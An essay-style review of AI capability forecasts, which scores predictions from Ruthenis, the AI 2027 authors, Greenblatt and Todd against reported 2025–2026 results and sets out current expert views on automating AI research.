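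The prediction that models would generalise poorly now looks less likely to be right. Training on office tasks improved a model's programming, and agents now match professionals on about two in five freelance projects. But agents still did poorly at open-ended research that no program could score.

The mathematical results matter most, because Ruthenis wrote in *A Bear Case* that if maths were solved, "it might invalidate the rest of my predictions." In September 2026 AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem, and AI proofs of other famous conjectures followed. Whether that counts as solving maths depends on the definition. Ruthenis also doubted that AI would change how mathematicians think, since nobody can easily check which new idea is worth developing. That doubt still has some support, as Patel quotes Toby Ord's view that there is very little evidence of AI asking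 powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics.

In the discussion below the essay, Ruthenis estimated a roughly 20 per cent chance that people would instead use models' skill at short maths and coding puzzles to build something that can improve itself rapidly. Several forecasters now consider a version of that outcome likely.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company fully automates coding and then reaches superintelligence, both in 2027. The group presented this as the most likely single course of events, but its median dates for these milestones were later.

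*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the events the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

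The length of coding task that models could complete grew at 104 per cent of the pace predicted by a central run of the group's forecasting model, but at only 66 per cent of the pace shown on the group's published graph, which contained an error.

During 2026 the forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, moved closer to its dates again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an "automated coder" as an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. Kokotajlo's median date for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Part of the change came from new data, which suggested that the length of task models could complete was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. Part came from Kokotajlo's judgement, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, that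 an automated coder would need to handle tasks equal to one year of human work instead of three. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

By August Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, while Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a simple calculation that shows why such dates vary so much. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up coding. They assume that u − 1 doubles every T months, so

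months until an automated coder = T × log₂[(u at that point − 1) / (u now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's central values were a speed-up of 2 now, a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for the speed-up minus 1. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. A doubling time of ten months moves the date to early 2030. A five-month doubling time also gives 2030 if the present speed-up is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo regards as about the lowest plausible value.

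METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed then changed the group's forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI contributed a factor of 1.7 to that acceleration, which puts reality five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4 per cent chance. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Lifland as saying that the previous median for reaching this level was about 2030.

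Their new methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these methods use the same figures from Anthropic and METR, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. If the true acceleration were only a factor of 1.3, the low end of METR's range, and AI caused the same share of it, AI would contribute a factor of about 1.2, and the August forecasts would need much less revision.

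### Greenblatt's forecasts

In May 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that at least the next two or three tenfold increases in computation for reinforcement learning would each bring roughly the same gain on software tasks. Companies had enough chips for about 30 times as much of this computation as OpenAI's o3 had used. Greenblatt thought that progress might slow once they reached that limit.

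The gains have not run out so far. We can't check the predicted relationship itself, because companies don't publish how much computation they use for this training.

Greenblatt then became more confident of fast progress. In April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his estimate of the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 per cent to just under 30. He also predicted that by the end of 2026 models would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person years or even decades, if the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. The deadline for that prediction is the end of this month.

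Greenblatt's estimate of the current speed-up was lower than METR's finding implies. Lifland and colleagues cite his private estimate that AI made the research staff of AI companies 1.7 times as productive. Under his formula, described earlier, that makes overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast (1.7^0.55). Staff would have to be about 2.6 times as productive for AI to make progress 1.7 times as fast. AI's help may have grown quickly between the two estimates, or one of them may be wrong.

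### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) scored his own forecasts alongside those of AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
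| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had expected faster progress than most, but did not expect FrontierMath scores to reach 97 per cent until 2030. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Company leaders were a little too optimistic: developments they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

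Todd gives two reasons for his early mistakes. He had assumed that progress would slow partway back to its pre-2024 pace, and it didn't. He had also misread low scores. On many tests, a score that rises from 2 to 4 per cent in six months is more likely to double again in the next six than to gain another two points. A score that doubles every six months goes from 2 to 32 per cent in two years.

Forecasters were even more surprised by AI's progress on open problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. Todd gave it a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027, because he expected a large gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight. AI solved such a problem in September 2026. This mistake is directly relevant to how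 far models can go beyond their training data, since many forecasters had expected that gap to last for decades.

Todd's conclusion fits 2026 better than 2025. A forecaster at Planned Obsolescence who registered predictions in December 2024 was somewhat too optimistic about 2025 benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. Respondents to the same survey expected a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81 per cent. The misses in Todd's table also aren't independent, because one general speed-up could have caused several of them.

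Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. Todd may have been too optimistic in expecting leading AI companies to reach $225 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

These results are evidence against a stall, at least in mathematics and programming. They are a weaker test of the slow-grind view, which is about what each gain requires as well as when it arrives. A model could score 94 per cent on FrontierMath either because its developer had paid for thousands of similar problems or because its skill had carried over from other work. A developer can also reach a target early by spending more.

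*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the recent acceleration. METR was confident that training computation was not the cause at Anthropic, but companies also spend money on data, staff and experiments.

Benchmarks also favour work that a program can score, where the slow view expects AI to improve first. The gap between such tests and messier work was central to Ruthenis's forecast. Ruthenis expected models to beat FrontierMath even sooner than they did, but still expected little change in other work.

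Internal records from AI companies now provide some evidence of such a gap. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, models at Google succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks that take a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI the figure is about 16 minutes, after an adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, or six to nine hours. The task lengths in the original *AI 2027* forecast are more than 100 times too long.

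The two kinds of figure measure slightly different things. Benchmark times come from generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the field might finish up to ten times as fast. Most of the remaining gap, a factor of three to four, probably reflects how messy real work is. Staff may also give AI the tasks they find hardest to specify.

Steady exponential growth would close even a 100-fold gap in seven doublings, or 28 months at four months per doubling. But between June and October the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend predicted. If that continues, the gap will widen, and automation dates extrapolated from benchmark trends will be too early.

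### Where forecasters stand now

Dwarkesh Patel, who had been a prominent sceptic, changed his mind on 13 November 2026. In June 2025 he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that models would eventually learn on the job as people do, but that it was "hard for me to see how that could happen within the next few years". Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

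Patel bases this partly on what AI companies report. Anthropic says that Claude led more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Over the summer, the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 worth. These figures show how much the companies use AI, but not how much it helps them.

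Patel mainly argues that mathematics is a preview of AI research. Mathematicians want new concepts and theories as well as proofs, so a machine that only proves things gives them only part of what they want. AI companies mostly want a method that works, whether or not anyone understands why. AI can therefore be useful to them without asking profound questions, if it can try huge numbers of ideas and connect results from different fields.

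As an example, Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Researchers already knew about attention, the transformer's central mechanism, which lets a network draw on distant parts of a text.

The comparison leaves out how hard it is to check whether an idea works. A computer can check a proof without running an experiment, but a company may have to train a large model to find out whether a new design works. We now know which combination of ideas led to the transformer, but researchers in 2015 would have had to test it against many others.

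Patel still thinks current models are less productive at work because they lack certain learning abilities. But he now thinks AI can take over AI research without those abilities, and that this research will then produce them.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, doubts the second step. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026), he agrees that within a few years models will be better than any person at engineering large computing systems. He expects this to make experiments much easier, but not to make the models "dramatically different in nature".

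Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also expects fast progress in the near term. In a debate with Kokotajlo that Patel hosted on 27 November, Erdil predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would control robots well enough to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. But his median date for full automation is 2040. He gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert within three years, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent.

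Erdil says that he and Kokotajlo differ mainly in how far they believe in a "software-only singularity", his name for a software intelligence explosion. The loop of AI improving AI software would have to continue through many tenfold improvements before it ran out, producing perhaps ten years of progress in six months, with a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this high odds. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is close to full automation, and that weaknesses such as models' need for so much data would disappear fairly quickly once progress sped up.
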